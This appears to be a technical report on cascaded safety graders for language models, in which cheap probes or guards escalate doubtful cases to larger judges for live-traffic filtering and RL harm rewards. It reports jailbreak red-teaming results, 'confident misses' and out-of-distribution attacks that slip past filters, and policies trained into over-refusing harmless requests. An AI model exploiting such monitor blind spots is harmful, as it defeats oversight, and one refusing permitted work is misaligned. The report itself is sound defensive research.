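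A length limit or a list of languages is therefore a sensible first version of the distance rule. Kramár and colleagues did not test escalation by distance, and their better probe designs solved most of the problem without it. Developers rarely have a guard's training data, but as familiar examples they can use texts on which they have already found the guard accurate.

A run can combine rules by escalating a rollout when any of them applies. The combined escalation rate is usually less than the sum of the rules' separate rates.

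### Training a router

A guard's score gives no direct information about whether the judge would do better. A router can learn this from examples. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRoute*, trained one to choose between two guard models, Llama Guard 3 in its 1B and 8B sizes:

1. Both guards graded the training examples in WildGuardMix, which come with harm labels.
2. An example got the router label 1 if the 1B guard was wrong and the 8B guard was right, and 0 in every other case.
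3. Few examples had the label 1, so another model wrote seven paraphrases of each example, and the team labeled these in the same way.
4. A small neural network learned to predict the label from the 1B guard's last hidden state, which the guard computes anyway.

On the WildGuardMix test set, the 1B guard had an F1 of 0.670 and the 8B guard 0.705. A perfect router would have reached 0.810 while using the 8B guard on only 5.09% of cases. It would have beaten the 8B guard by keeping the 1B guard's verdict whenever only the 8B guard was wrong. No real router can do this reliably, because perfect routing requires having the correct answer in advance.

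The team compared the trained router with a rule that escalated whenever the 1B guard's entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was above 0.5. For a yes-or-no verdict, this rule escalates any case with a harm probability between about 0.11 and 0.89. The F1 scores below measure how well the two methods pick out the cases with label 1, not how well they detect harm.

| Test set | Entropy rule | Router |
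|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, responses | 0.295 | 0.543 |
| HarmBench | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| OpenAI moderation data | 0.417 | 0.350 |
| Average of six test sets | 0.347 | 0.496 |

The router was clearly better on average but far from perfect, and it did worse on OpenAI's data. With a different 8B guard as the second stage, the averages were 0.365 and 0.527, and the router again did worse on OpenAI's data. The router's cascade came close to the 8B guard in its final harm grades and added less delay than the entropy rule.

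The comparison slightly disadvantaged the entropy rule because its threshold was fixed. When the team used temperature scaling to match the 1B guard's probabilities to its actual accuracy, the rule's average fell to 0.166. Temperature scaling changes how many cases fall above the threshold, but not their order from most to least certain. Choosing the threshold on labeled data would have removed the difference caused by scaling and might have narrowed the router's lead. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) similarly concludes that how well a router ranks cases matters more than whether its probabilities are accurate.

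The router needs the small guard's hidden state as input. When Lee and colleagues replaced the 1B guard's hidden state with features from a separate text encoder, the router overfitted badly. Adding the 8B guard's hidden state improved accuracy, but computing it made the cascade slower than using the 8B guard alone.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) suggests training separate routers for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts, because errors in the first are missed harms and errors in the second are false alarms. Sandoval and Topcu trained linear probes on the hidden states of three safety classifiers to predict when their verdicts were wrong. Using a separate probe for each type of verdict gave higher agreement with the developer's rules than a single shared probe in all 60 comparisons.

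Sandoval and Topcu reversed any verdict that the probe rated more likely wrong than right, without using a second stage. This recovered between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had missed, but in three of the six tests it also raised the share of safe items blocked, by up to 7 percentage points. Sending those verdicts to a judge instead would take more compute but should avoid many of the new errors. The labels treated as correct came from GPT-5-Nano, a small language model applying written rules, so a developer can train such a probe without collecting thousands of human labels. However, a probe trained this way learns to predict when the guard disagrees with the judge that supplied the labels, including when that judge is wrong.

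### Cascades that filter live traffic

The largest cascades with published results protect chatbots from misuse. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes itself as the first paper to put probes in front of language-model monitors, and systems at Anthropic and Google DeepMind soon followed.

Anthropic's current design uses a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5's hidden states to screen every exchange for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. The average includes the probe's score because the two make fairly different mistakes. In tests on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards, the Haiku classifier's scores agreed less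 with the probe's than with those of another fine-tuned classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues compare four generations of the system. In their tests, a jailbreak is high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Relative compute | Production traffic refused | High-risk jailbreaks found |
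|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The last system uses about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but the cascade accounts for only part of this. A newer second-stage classifier and other efficiency improvements cut compute about threefold, from 150 to roughly 50. Screening with the probe cuts it by a further factor of about 14. The cost formula gives a similar figure, because the probe uses almost no compute and escalates about 5.5% of traffic, and 5.5% of 50 is 2.75. Anthropic estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

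The 5.5% and the 0.05% come from a month of shadow deployment, in which the system ran alongside real traffic. If the system refuses 0.05% of traffic after escalating 5.5%, the second stage clears more than 99 of every 100 exchanges it receives. Each false alarm at the first stage only adds one call to the second, so the first stage can raise far more of them than would be acceptable in a classifier that refused requests on its own. The refusal rate is well below the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original system, but slightly above the rates for the two systems just before it. Testers found so few jailbreaks in the last three systems that the difference among them could easily be chance.

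Kramár and colleagues use the middling rule with two thresholds. The probe's classification stands when its score is very low or very high, and cases in between go to Gemini 2.5 Flash for classification. The researchers tested this cascade on nine sets of prompts, including ordinary coding requests, harmless security questions, long prompts and jailbreaks. Their main measure is a weighted average of the error rates, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks.

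On this measure, Flash alone had an error of 2.04% and the selected probe 2.64%. The cascade had a lower error than Flash at about one-fiftieth of the cost, which means sending about 2% of prompts to Flash, since the probe costs almost nothing. The lowest error came at a higher escalation rate, which Kramár and colleagues give as 8% in most of the paper and about 3% in an appendix. Escalating more prompts than that raised the error, because Flash misclassified some that the probe had classified correctly. For example, Flash wrongly flagged 14.1% of short, harmless security questions, compared with 6.7% for the probe.

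The error bars overlap, so the results don't establish that the cascade is more accurate than Flash. The team also compared thresholds on the test data, which makes the best threshold look slightly better than it would on new prompts. The saving is more certain because it comes mostly from not calling Flash.

The small classifiers that OpenAI runs before its internal safety judge, Safety Reasoner, detect topics instead of harm. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives biology and self-harm as examples. A harmful answer about biology still looks like biology, so a topic filter may be harder to fool than a harm filter. However, it saves less compute when the topic is common. For instance, if a fifth of the training prompts concerned biology, a fifth of the rollouts would go to the judge, however harmless they were.

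In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute, so the second stage of a cascade can still use a lot of compute after small classifiers filter its inputs. OpenAI often begins a launch with strict rules and heavy use of Safety Reasoner, then adjusts the rules as it learns more about the risks. The 16% covers all safety reasoning, and OpenAI gives no escalation rate, so the figure doesn't show how much compute the small classifiers save.

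All three companies filter live traffic, where harm is rare and the filtered model doesn't learn from each verdict. In a training run, harm can be common, and every verdict changes the policy. The first difference alone can raise the escalation rate a lot. With sensitivity s, false-positive rate f and harm rate h, the oversensitive rule escalates

e = h × s + (1 − h) × f

With a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 10%, this gives:

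| Harm rate | Escalation rate | TFLOP per rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% | 149 |
| 6.25% | 15.3% | 66 |
| 1% | 10.9% | 56 |

A harm rate of 50% is realistic at the start of a run on harmful prompts. In the Qwen Team's experiment, the large judge found 52.5% of Qwen3-4B's direct answers unsafe before training. A developer who budgets for the 5.5% in Anthropic's system could therefore need almost ten times as many judge calls in the first steps. The share of answers sent to the judge falls as the policy improves, but with these rates it can't drop below 10% because false alarms remain.

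### Choosing the thresholds

The right thresholds depend on the policy's own rollouts, so a developer should choose them from a labeled sample of those rollouts and not from a public benchmark. The procedure has six steps:

1. Draw one rollout from each of about 2,000 training prompts. Eight rollouts from each of 250 prompts would be less informative, because responses to the same prompt tend to cause the same mistakes.
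2. Grade every rollout with both the guard and the judge. At $0.056 per call, the judge costs about $115 for 2,048 rollouts.
3. Have people label the rollouts, or at least every disagreement and a random share of the agreements. Agreements matter because both graders can be wrong together.
4. Decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed harmful rollout.
5. Sort the rollouts by guard score and count each grader's mistakes in every score range. Escalate the ranges where a judge call removes the most error, and stop when further calls are no longer worth their cost.
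6. Test the chosen thresholds on labeled rollouts that played no part in choosing them.

Suppose the sample has 2,048 rollouts, 128 of them harmful, and the guard has the same error rates as in the earlier example. It misses 16 harmful rollouts and raises 96 false alarms. The other counts are also invented:

| Guard's harm score | Rollouts | Guard: missed / false alarms | Judge: missed / false alarms |
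|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | 1,500 | 4 / 0 | 1 / 15 |
| 0.02 to 0.10 | 250 | 4 / 0 | 1 / 5 |
| 0.10 to 0.50 | 90 | 8 / 0 | 2 / 4 |
| 0.50 to 0.90 | 88 | 0 / 66 | 2 / 6 |
| Above 0.90 | 120 | 0 / 30 | 2 / 6 |

If one miss counts as much as five false alarms, escalating the range from 0.50 to 0.90 reduces the weighted error from 66 to 16 with 88 calls, or 0.57 per call. The range from 0.10 to 0.50 gives 0.29 per call, the one above 0.90 gives 0.12, and the one from 0.02 to 0.10 gives 0.04. Below 0.02, the judge's new false alarms cancel out the misses it corrects. Adding the ranges in that order gives these choices:

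| Scores sent to the judge | Escalation rate | Missed | False alarms | Weighted error | TFLOP per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 16 | 96 | 176 | 32 |
| 0.50 to 0.90 | 4.3% | 18 | 36 | 126 | 42 |
| 0.10 to 0.90 | 8.7% | 12 | 40 | 100 | 51 |
| 0.10 and above | 14.6% | 14 | 16 | 86 | 64 |
| 0.02 and above | 26.8% | 11 | 21 | 76 | 91 |
| All, without the guard | 100% | 8 | 36 | 76 | 222 |

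Sending every rollout with a guard score of 0.02 or higher to the judge gives the same weighted error as judging everything, with 41% of the compute. It misses three more harmful rollouts, but raises enough fewer false alarms to offset them. If the developer will accept no more than 12 misses, the rule that uses the least compute is to send scores from 0.10 to 0.90. With individual scores instead of five ranges, a program can search for both thresholds at once. Kramár and colleagues give a fast version that starts by sending everything to the large model, then shifts rollouts to the small one from both ends of the score range, wherever that adds the least error per call saved.

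Limiting the overall error rate is risky when harm is uncommon. *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds the confidence cutoff that uses the least compute while keeping the small model's uncorrected disagreements with the large one below a chosen share of all cases. With a limit of 5% and a harm rate of 6.25%, a cascade could miss 80% of the harmful rollouts and still meet the limit, so the limit should apply separately to the harmful rollouts.

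The weights given to misses and false alarms can change the result as much as the choice of grader. When Kramár and colleagues raised the weight on missed attacks fivefold, the same type of probe missed 42.5% of a set of automatically disguised attacks instead of 69.6%, but false alarms on ordinary traffic rose from 0.2% to 0.7%. A company filtering millions of harmless requests may reasonably care most about those false alarms, but a harm reward probably needs a much higher relative weight on misses.

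The sample also shows whether a cascade is worth building. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of graders for educational assessment, gives two conditions. The small model has to be less accurate on the cases it escalates than on the ones it keeps, and the large model has to be more accurate than the small one on the escalated cases. Both conditions held for the Claude, GPT and Gemini pairs in the study, but the escalation rate ranged from 7% for Claude to 47% for GPT. The GPT pair also gained the least on escalated cases, because many of them were fairly easy. A threshold that suits one guard can therefore waste compute when used with another.

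Some disagreements come from the safety rules themselves. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which studies when an automated content moderator should pass a case to a person, distinguishes missing information from gaps in the written policy. If people can't agree on a rollout because the rules don't cover it, a larger judge won't resolve the disagreement, and the developer should rewrite the rules before choosing thresholds.

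Testing on fresh rollouts matters because a threshold partly fits the noise in the sample used to choose it. In one test in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a cascade trailed the best single judge by 1.4 points when the threshold was chosen on the test data itself and by 3.0 points when it was chosen on other data. The number of harmful rollouts in the test also limits how precisely a developer can measure the miss rate. Twelve misses out of 128 harmful rollouts is 9.4%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 16%. To narrow that range, a developer can label extra rollouts from prompts that often produce harm and give them less weight so that the sample still represents the whole run.

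## Training on grades from a cascade

A cascade that filters live traffic only has to put each response on the correct side of a threshold. When its grades serve as a training reward, they also have to be comparable, because GRPO computes advantages from the differences between rewards within a group. If the guard scores seven rollouts and the judge scores the eighth, part of the difference in scores may come from the graders rather than the responses.

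### Two scales in one group

Suppose a group has four equally harmless rollouts, and the cascade escalates a rollout to the judge when the guard's harm score is from 0.10 to 0.90. The guard scores three rollouts below 0.10, and each gets a reward of 1 minus its score. The fourth scores 0.30, so it goes to the judge, which classifies it as harmless. Its reward depends on the judge's scale. A judge that outputs only 0 or 1 gives it 1, while one that scores ordinary harmless responses four out of five gives it 0.80.

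| Rollout | Guard's harm score | Reward, 0-or-1 judge | Advantage | Reward, five-point judge | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.97 | +0.72 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.96 | −0.53 | 0.96 | +0.57 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.95 | −1.07 | 0.95 | +0.43 |
| D | 0.30 | 1.00 (judge) | +1.60 | 0.80 (judge) | −1.72 |

With the 0-or-1 judge, the response that the guard rated most suspicious gets the largest advantage, because the guard's scores never reach 1. With the five-point judge, the same response gets −1.72, almost exactly what it would get if it were the only harmful one in the group. Neither judge has made a mistake, but over many groups the first would teach the policy to write text that the guard is uncertain about, and the second would teach it to avoid such text, for instance by refusing.

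Real graders can differ widely in how far their rewards spread within a group. Lee and colleagues measured this spread in their training runs with the Jev classifier, leaving out groups with no spread. The standard deviation was about 0.41 when the grader answered 0 or 1, and 0.06 when the reward was a probability. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports a similar problem in training image generators, where the reward with the highest variance dominates when rewards with very different spreads are added together.

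The remedy in that work is to normalize each reward within the group before combining the rewards. This doesn't work for a cascade, where the judge may have graded only one rollout in the group. A single score equals its own mean, so it would be 0 after normalization however harmful the judge found the response.

### Putting both graders on one scale

The simplest fix is to have both graders output only 0 or 1. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) uses such a cascade as a training reward in mathematics. A fixed program checks each answer, and a language model rechecks only the answers the program rejects. The cascade accepts about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers than the program alone, and over 98% of the answers it accepts are still correct. A harm cascade could likewise send the judge only what the guard flags and use the final verdict as the reward.

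Rounding a grader's probability to 0 or 1 produces more groups with identical scores. On harmful prompts, Lee and colleagues found identical scores within 92% of groups when they rounded Jev's probability, compared with 70–75% when they didn't. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small policies on medical and science questions, using judges that gave either true-or-false verdicts or ratings from 0 to 10. Ratings produced fewer ties in all eight settings and better policies in 10 of 16 comparisons. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, ratings led to better policies in seven of eight comparisons, although they matched the reference labels less often than the true-or-false verdicts did. With a weaker 3B judge, ratings led to better policies in only three of eight.

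To keep finer scores, a developer can translate each grader's output into the probability that the response is harmful. The labeled sample used to choose the cascade's thresholds already contains the necessary counts. In the invented sample of 2,048 rollouts, with scores from 0.10 to 0.90 going to the judge, they are:

| Final grade | Rollouts | Truly harmful | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard, below 0.02 | 1,500 | 4 (0.3%) | 0.997 |
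| Guard, 0.02 to 0.10 | 250 | 4 (1.6%) | 0.984 |
| Judge, "safe" | 142 | 4 (2.8%) | 0.972 |
| Judge, "harmful" | 36 | 26 (72%) | 0.278 |
| Guard, above 0.90 | 120 | 90 (75%) | 0.250 |

Rollouts A, B and C now get 0.984 and D gets 0.972. The scores are now comparable, but GRPO would still give D an advantage of −1.73 because it divides by the standard deviation. Calibration must therefore be combined with a second change, such as subtracting the mean of the *other* rollouts' scores and skipping the division, as RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) does. D's advantage is then −0.012. If the judge had called D harmful, its advantage would have been −0.706, almost 60 times as large.

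Each of the top three rows has only four harmful rollouts, so the differences among them are mostly noise, and a developer could reasonably give all three the same reward. The table also goes out of date as training succeeds, because false alarms become a larger share of the flags. With a quarter as many harmful rollouts and the same error rates, the reward for a "harmful" verdict from the judge should rise from 0.278 to about 0.61.

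A different method uses the less trusted grader only to rank answers that the more trusted grader scored the same. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with a 0-or-1 answer checker and a reward model that gives continuous scores. They rescaled the reward model's scores to between −0.05 and 0.05 for answers the checker rejected and between 0.95 and 1.05 for those it accepted, so a rejected answer can never outscore an accepted one.

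| Reward | Four easily checked tests, average | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Checker alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Weighted sum of both, three weightings | 55.9 to 58.7 | 60.2 to 61.4 |
| Bands | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| Bands, with extra weight on prompts where scores vary | 62.0 | 73.2 |

Adding the two rewards was no better than using the checker alone. In a harm cascade, the final verdict could determine the band, and the guard's score, which is available for every rollout, could determine the position within it. But when every response in a group is safe, the rescaling would still stretch their scores to fill the whole band. This would train the policy to lower its guard score even when nothing is wrong, and refusing is an easy way to do that.

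### Sending whole groups to the judge

The scale problem disappears if the same grader scores the whole group. The guard still checks every rollout, but if one is doubtful, all eight in the group go to the judge. The judge can use any scale without calibration.

Escalating whole groups takes many more calls than escalating single rollouts. If the guard's score is uncertain for 10% of rollouts, spread at random, then 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, of groups contain at least one. The example run would escalate about 73 of its 128 groups, which takes about 583 calls per step instead of 102. Compute rises from 54 to about 158 TFLOP per rollout, not far below the 222 needed to judge every rollout.

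The real figure should be lower, because a borderline prompt tends to produce several borderline responses. If doubtful rollouts always came in full groups of eight, the share would stay at 10%. The calibration sample has only one rollout per prompt, so it can't be used to estimate the real figure. Running the guard alone over a few hundred complete groups would provide an estimate without calling the judge.

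### Escalating pairs of responses

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, compare responses in pairs instead of scoring each one separately. Their first stage is a *pairwise reward model*, which reads a prompt with two responses and estimates how much better the first one is. They trained it from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,766 pairs in which people had marked the better response. Its output d is positive if the model rates the first response higher, and 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ) is the estimated probability that people would prefer that response.

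The model also reports an uncertainty, u, which measures how far a pair lies from the training data. Xu and colleagues replaced the model's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical method whose uncertainty grows away from the examples it has seen. The formula is

u = √(1 + 10v)

where v is close to 0 if the training pairs cover this region of the model's hidden states well, and larger if they don't. Computing u takes no second pass through the model. The routing rule is then:

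- If u is at or below a threshold, such as 1.30, keep the model's own d.
- If u is above it, ask DeepSeek-R1 which response is better, and set d to 2 for the first, −2 for the second, or 0 for a tie.

A d near 0 can have two causes. The two responses may be about equally good, in which case people themselves disagree about them and a stronger model's choice adds little. Or the 8B model may be unsure because its training data contained nothing similar, in which case a judge with broader knowledge may well choose correctly. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty *aleatoric* and the second *epistemic*. Xu and colleagues escalate only on the second, so they use distance from the training data instead of d. Their rule is similar to the distance rule for single responses.

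They chose pairs because a reward model trained on preferences learns only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt would leave all its preferences unchanged. Two equally good models can give the same response very different scores, so the gap between their scores doesn't measure uncertainty. A guard trained on "safe" and "unsafe" labels doesn't have this problem, because its scores have a fixed meaning, so harm grading can use single responses. Lee and colleagues left the pairwise method out of their tests because it doesn't fit a judge that scores one response at a time.

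Pairwise differences are enough for training. In RLOO, a response's advantage is its score minus the mean score of the others, which is the same as the average of its differences from them. For K responses,

Aᵢ = (sum of dᵢⱼ over the other responses j) / (K − 1)

Suppose the reward model puts responses A and B each 0.3 above C and 0.6 above D, and puts C 0.3 above D. It is unsure which of A and B is better, and the judge chooses A, so the difference between A and B changes from 0 to 2.

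| Response | Differences from the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A | +2.0, +0.3, +0.6 | +0.97 |
| B | −2.0, +0.3, +0.6 | −0.37 |
| C | −0.3, −0.3, +0.3 | −0.10 |
| D | −0.6, −0.6, −0.3 | −0.50 |

B now ranks below C, although the reward model rated B higher and the judge never compared the two. B lost more in its comparison with the best response than it gained by beating C and D. Using pairs therefore doesn't remove the scale problem, because the ranking still depends on how much a judge's win counts, which is 2 here. If a win counted as 0.4, B would get +0.17 and come second. On the reward model's scale, a difference of 2 corresponds to 88% confidence, which happens to match DeepSeek-R1's accuracy of 88.1% on RM-Bench, a test of whether a grader prefers the better of two responses. A win from a judge that is right 75% of the time should count as about 1.1.

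### What the judge added

Xu and colleagues first tested the cascade on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with known answers. For comparison, they also sent the judge the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

| Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, by uncertainty | Accuracy, at random | Safety pairs, by uncertainty | Safety pairs, at random | Time, by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 89.4% | 89.4% | 107 s |
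| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 89.8% | 89.5% | 245 s |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 89.8% | 90.2% | 540 s |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 90.0% | 91.6% | 609 s |
| 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 1,113 s |

Escalating 42.5% of the pairs by uncertainty recovered most of the judge's lead in a little over half the time. Escalating the same number at random took only 541 seconds, so the uncertain pairs seem to be harder and need longer reasoning.

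The overall gains may not carry over to harm grading. Accuracy on the safety pairs rose only from 89.4% to 90.0%, while random escalation reached 91.6%. Escalation had little room to help, because the judge alone was only 1.7 points more accurate than the 8B model. Results on RM-Bench were similar. With 44.1% of pairs escalated, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 83.5% in mathematics and from 54.2% to 78.3% in programming, but only from 91.2% to 92.7% in safety.

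For the training test, the team used RLOO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 19,456 prompts, with four responses to each. The aim was general helpfulness, and safety was one of six criteria in the judge's instructions. Arena-Hard measures how often a stronger model prefers the policy's answers to those of an older GPT-4:

| Training | Pairs sent to the judge | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 24.5% |
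| Reward model only | 0% | 28.1% |
| Random escalation | 6.4% | 26.5% |
| Random escalation | 17.5% | 28.5% |
| Escalation by uncertainty | 6.6% | 28.9% |
| Escalation by uncertainty | 18.3% | 29.8% |

The judge added 1.7 points to the 3.6 that the reward model achieved alone. Each win rate has a margin of error of about 2 points, and sending 6.4% of pairs to the judge at random made the policy 1.6 points worse than sending none, which is hard to explain except as noise. On AlpacaEval 2.0, another comparison of general answers, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 25.4% without the judge to 26.5% with 18.3% escalation. Escalating by uncertainty beat random escalation at all three thresholds on both tests, so uncertainty is probably the better way to choose pairs. But the team did not train with the judge grading every pair, so it is impossible to tell how much of the judge's value the cascade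 kept.

### Eight grades or 28 comparisons

A group of K responses contains K(K − 1) / 2 pairs, so comparing every pair in Xu and colleagues' groups of four takes 6 comparisons instead of 4 single grades. A group of eight takes 28 comparisons instead of 8 grades, and the example run would need 3,584 comparisons per step instead of 1,024 single-grading calls.

Escalating only some pairs to the judge keeps the number of calls manageable. Xu and colleagues sent the judge between 92 and 276 of the 1,536 pairs in each batch. At their limit of 200 requests a minute, that takes less than a minute and a half. A group of eight responses has 28 pairs, so escalating 18.3% of them would take about 5 judge calls. Above 28.6%, grading each response once would take fewer calls.

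In the first stage, Xu and colleagues run the reward model on each pair of responses in both orders, because it may favor whichever comes first. For eight responses, that means 56 passes. With the example's safety rules in every call, a pass covers 2,700 tokens and takes 43 TFLOP on an 8B model, so the first stage takes about 2,400 TFLOP per group. The large judge could grade all eight responses singly with 1,776 TFLOP. With prefix caching, the first stage takes about 720 TFLOP and grading singly with the large judge takes about 1,030. The cascade then uses less compute, but only slightly less once the judge's own comparisons are added.

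Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, measured how much compute the choice uses in a real training run. They trained a 7B policy to write research reports, generating eight reports per question and grading them with a 72B judge. In a *tournament*, the judge compares two reports at a time and only the winner advances, so a group of eight takes seven calls. Repeating the tournament with new pairings gives a finer ranking.

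| Grading | Judge calls per group | Training time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single grades, average of five methods | 8 | 11.5 h | 39.0 |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 h | 46.3 |
| One tournament | 7 | 59.7 h | 42.4 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 67.8 h | 52.3 |
| Four tournaments | 28 | 73.1 h | 46.3 |

One tournament took five times as long as single grading despite making fewer calls, so the number of calls explains little of the time. The grader has to read two long reports for each comparison, and each round can start only after the previous one finishes.

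Comparisons scored higher than single grades, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Each score comes from one run, and adding a fourth tournament lowered the score by 6 points, so chance must have a large effect. After a second pass through the data, the best method with single grades scored 50.7 and all-pairs comparison scored 50.6. The same 72B model was also the judge in both training and the final test.

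Other evidence points the opposite way. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini choose the best of four responses. Grading each response separately recovered 26.2% of the possible improvement, while comparing all six pairs recovered 12.3% and used 2.4 times as many tokens. In a small trial with GPT-5, separate grades recovered 79.8% and comparisons 68.6%.

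Another drawback of comparisons for grading harm is that they rank the responses in a group without showing whether any of them is harmful. The ranking is useful when all eight are harmful, because the policy can still learn from the least bad one. But if all eight are harmless, any result other than a tie trains the policy on a difference that doesn't matter. Single grades on a shared scale therefore seem the better default for a harm reward.

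### A cascade as a harm reward

Most published work on selective judging only evaluates the judgments and doesn't train a policy on them. For example, *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that a confidence threshold of 0.9 would keep Jev's verdict on 3,744 comparisons and escalate 1,106. The November 2026 experiment by Lee and colleagues appears to be the only published test of a cascade as a harm reward.

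On harmful prompts, the team used the middling rule. If Jev's probability of harm was between 0.07 and 0.93, GPT-4o-mini graded the response 0 or 1. Otherwise the reward was 1 minus Jev's probability. On other prompts, the policy lost reward for refusing. The team trained two policies with GRPO, twice each, and compared the cascade with each of its graders alone. For both runs, the table gives the share of HarmBench attacks that succeeded and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking OR-Bench-Hard requests that the policy refused.

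| Policy | Harm reward | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Before training | 28.7% | 28.7% |
| | Jev alone | 4.0%, 15.3% | 25.6%, 15.7% |
| | Cascade | 2.3%, 9.7% | 49.7%, 39.3% |
| | GPT-4o-mini alone | 6.0%, 7.7% | 29.7%, 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Before training | 24.0% | 17.9% |
| | Jev alone | 5.3%, 4.7% | 47.8%, 76.9% |
| | Cascade | 6.0%, 23.7% | 74.3%, 17.7% |
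| | GPT-4o-mini alone | 17.0%, 19.7% | 19.2%, 15.5% |

On Llama, the cascade's lower attack success rates are within the margin of error, but the rise in refusals is not. On Qwen, one of the two cascade runs ended almost as vulnerable to attack as the untrained model. Training with the cascade was also unstable. In one Llama run, 51% of attacks succeeded after 100 steps, but only 2.3% did by the end. One run graded by GPT-4o-mini alone collapsed even further, so the instability may be due to that judge or to chance rather than to the cascade.

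The judge's mistakes are a likely cause of the refusals. In a human-labeled sample, GPT-4o-mini caught 7 of the 9 harmful responses in the escalated range but also flagged 18 of the 31 harmless ones. Each false alarm gives a harmless response a 0 in a group whose other scores may all be above 0.93, so that response receives close to the largest possible penalty. The policy would quickly learn to avoid borderline answers. Lee and colleagues didn't test the cascade with both graders on a common scale, so their results can't separate the effect of false alarms from the effect of mixing scales.

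They recommend using language-model judges for monitoring but not in the reward. Their evidence doesn't support so broad a recommendation, because GPT-4o-mini is a small, older model that answered in at most 12 tokens, without reasoning first. On the same sample, the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol caught 8 of the 9 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 8 of the 31 harmless ones. Nobody has yet trained a policy on a cascade with a judge of that quality.

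## Finding the harm that the cheap grader misses

When the guard classifies a harmful rollout as safe with high confidence, the rollout never reaches the judge and earns almost the full reward, however good the judge is. Lee and colleagues call this a *confident miss*.

On the WildGuardTest benchmark, Jev's 30 confident misses were 11.2% of all the harmful responses. When two open guard models could escalate the same share of responses as Jev, 19.4%, Llama Guard 3 confidently missed 10.9% of the harmful responses and WildGuard missed 12.4%. Each also missed about half of Jev's 30, whereas independent errors would have produced an overlap of three or four. Adding a second guard would therefore catch only about half of the first one's confident misses.

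Escalating more cases helps, but it takes a lot of judge calls. When Lee and colleagues raised Jev's confidence threshold from 0.93 to 0.99, its confident misses fell to 1.9% of harmful responses, but 63% of all responses went to the judge. Some guards produce too few intermediate scores for this to work. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a guard that reasons before its verdict and found that 99.8% of its scores were 0 or 1.

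A guard's accuracy doesn't show how many confident misses to expect. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are among the most accurate guards but have less reliable confidence scores, and Qwen3Guard makes relatively many of its errors with over 90% confidence.

### Unfamiliar text

Confident misses are most common on text unlike the guard's training data. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage filter for prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards. The filter applies fixed text patterns first, then a classifier based on word frequencies, and then a small neural model if the classifier's score is between 0.35 and 0.65.

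The classifier alone missed about 4% of attacks from familiar sources. The first two stages missed 2,307 (72%) of 3,196 attacks from five sources that the classifier had not trained on. The neural model caught only 397 of these, because most of the others never reached it. When the neural model screened every prompt, it caught 97.5% of the same attacks but also flagged about 41 of the 100 harmless prompts in the test.

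Majhi and colleagues describe all 2,307 as confident misses. But the 397 that the third stage recovered must have been escalated, so at most 1,910, or 60% of the attacks, were confident misses. A word-frequency classifier is much cruder than a guard model, so we shouldn't expect a figure this high in a training run. A guard model could still miss harm for the same reason. The classifier had learned almost nothing about the new vocabulary and gave these prompts low harm scores instead of middling ones.

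Routers can fail on unfamiliar text too. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) studied routers that predict which of several models would answer a request harmfully and then choose a safer one. The predictions' AUROC, the probability of ranking a harmful case above a harmless one (0.5 is chance), was 0.856 on requests from categories the router had trained on. With whole categories held out, it fell to 0.651, and the tuned router almost always sent every request to the same model. Choosing a model is a different task from grading a rollout, but it is worth testing graders the same way, holding out one type of harm at a time, to find weaknesses that would not show up with a random split.

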